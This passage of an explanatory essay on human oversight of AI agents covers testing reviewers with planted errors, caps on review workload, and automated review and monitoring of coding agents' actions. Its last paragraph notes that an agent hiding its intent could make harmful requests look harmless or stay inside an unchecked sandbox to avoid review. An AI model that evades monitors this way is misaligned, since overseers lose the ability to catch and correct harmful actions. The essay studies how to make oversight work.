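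The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But showing users what a command would do to their files might help more than showing them fewer commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it examined.

### Limits based on planted errors

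Airports already test their screeners during ordinary work by planting artificial images of weapons and other threats in the X-ray images of passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent of them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message appears whenever a screener misses one, so screeners, unlike cytotechnologists, learn about the mistake within seconds.

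An employer could do the same with AI reviewers and use the results to set their workload. If 2 percent of the items in the staffing example were planted errors, a reviewer who handled 145 items a day would see about 100 of them in seven weeks. If she had to catch at least 86 to pass, a reviewer who catches 80 percent on average would still pass about 8 percent of the time, and one who catches 90 percent would fail about 7 percent of the time. This test would be more reliable than six months of rereading a tenth of a cytotechnologist's normal slides.

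The employer could repeat the test at several workloads and choose the highest one at which reviewers still catch enough errors. Ann Moriarty suggested essentially this for Pap tests. It would let fast, accurate reviewers do more and reveal those who miss errors even with plenty of time.

The results depend on which errors the employer plants. An employer who wanted a high limit could choose obvious ones, so an outside body would need to supply or approve them. Planted errors also can't include types that nobody has thought of. Reid and colleagues suggest also using real cases from the past. Experts would take as much time as they needed to establish the correct answers, and the employer would then see how many errors its reviewers catch at their normal workload.

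*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future audits under the EU AI Act will range from simple checklists to experiments of this kind. It also notes that experiments require substantial expertise, which many small organizations lack. A law could therefore combine the two approaches, with a fixed default cap and a higher limit for employers who show that their reviewers stay accurate. New York's current limit on slides works similarly for individual screeners.

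### Sending people fewer items

Companies can also reduce the workload by sending people only some actions to review. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, easily reversed actions and keep human review for those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or potentially very harmful.

Removing the safest items from human review saves less work than it appears to, because those items are quick to review. Suppose the company in the staffing example stops sending people the safest 6,000 of its 10,000 outputs, and all 1,500 that need investigation are among the remaining 4,000. The average review then takes six minutes instead of 3.3, and one person can handle 80 items a day. Reviewing 60 percent fewer items therefore reduces the staff by only 28 percent, from 69 reviewers to 50. The company would also have to lower a cap of 145 items a day, because reviewers could reach that number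 only when the easy items were included.

Automated first review goes further by letting a second AI system make most of the decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own coding agents. In its example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside a restricted area where it needs no permission. The reviewing system checks the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative in four of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other three, which is too few questions for a cap on human reviewers to matter much.

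Screening with software can save a large company a great deal of reviewer time. OpenAI used software to monitor tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 raised alerts serious enough to go to human teams, according to IT Brief UK. If there were 20 million sessions, having people spend 1.5 minutes checking each one would have taken about 600 full-time reviewers over those five months, and 13.5 minutes each would have taken more than 5,000.

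Naito rejects this solution because a person who remains accountable for the result would have to verify the AI verifier too. He is right that someone has to verify it, but they can test it on planted errors, as they would a person, instead of repeating every review. Anthropic's automated check refused 89 percent of the dangerous commands in its experiment, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. The experiment compared the company's own product with people who did not know what the study was measuring, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

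Adding human review to the automated check would have made little difference in that experiment. The software allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the software's. The testers seem to have had particular trouble with the commands the software missed.

People who review only the rare cases that software sends them may also lose the skill to judge them. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice, much as physicians who read mammograms must read a minimum number. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

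A company that relies on automated review has to find out what the software wrongly approves. People could reread a random sample of the approvals, but harmful ones may be too rare for that to work well. If seven of the 713 actions approved in OpenAI's illustration were harmful, a random sample of 70 would contain none of them about half the time. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent hiding its intent could make a harmful request look harmless, or stay inside the restricted area, where the reviewing system never checks its actions.
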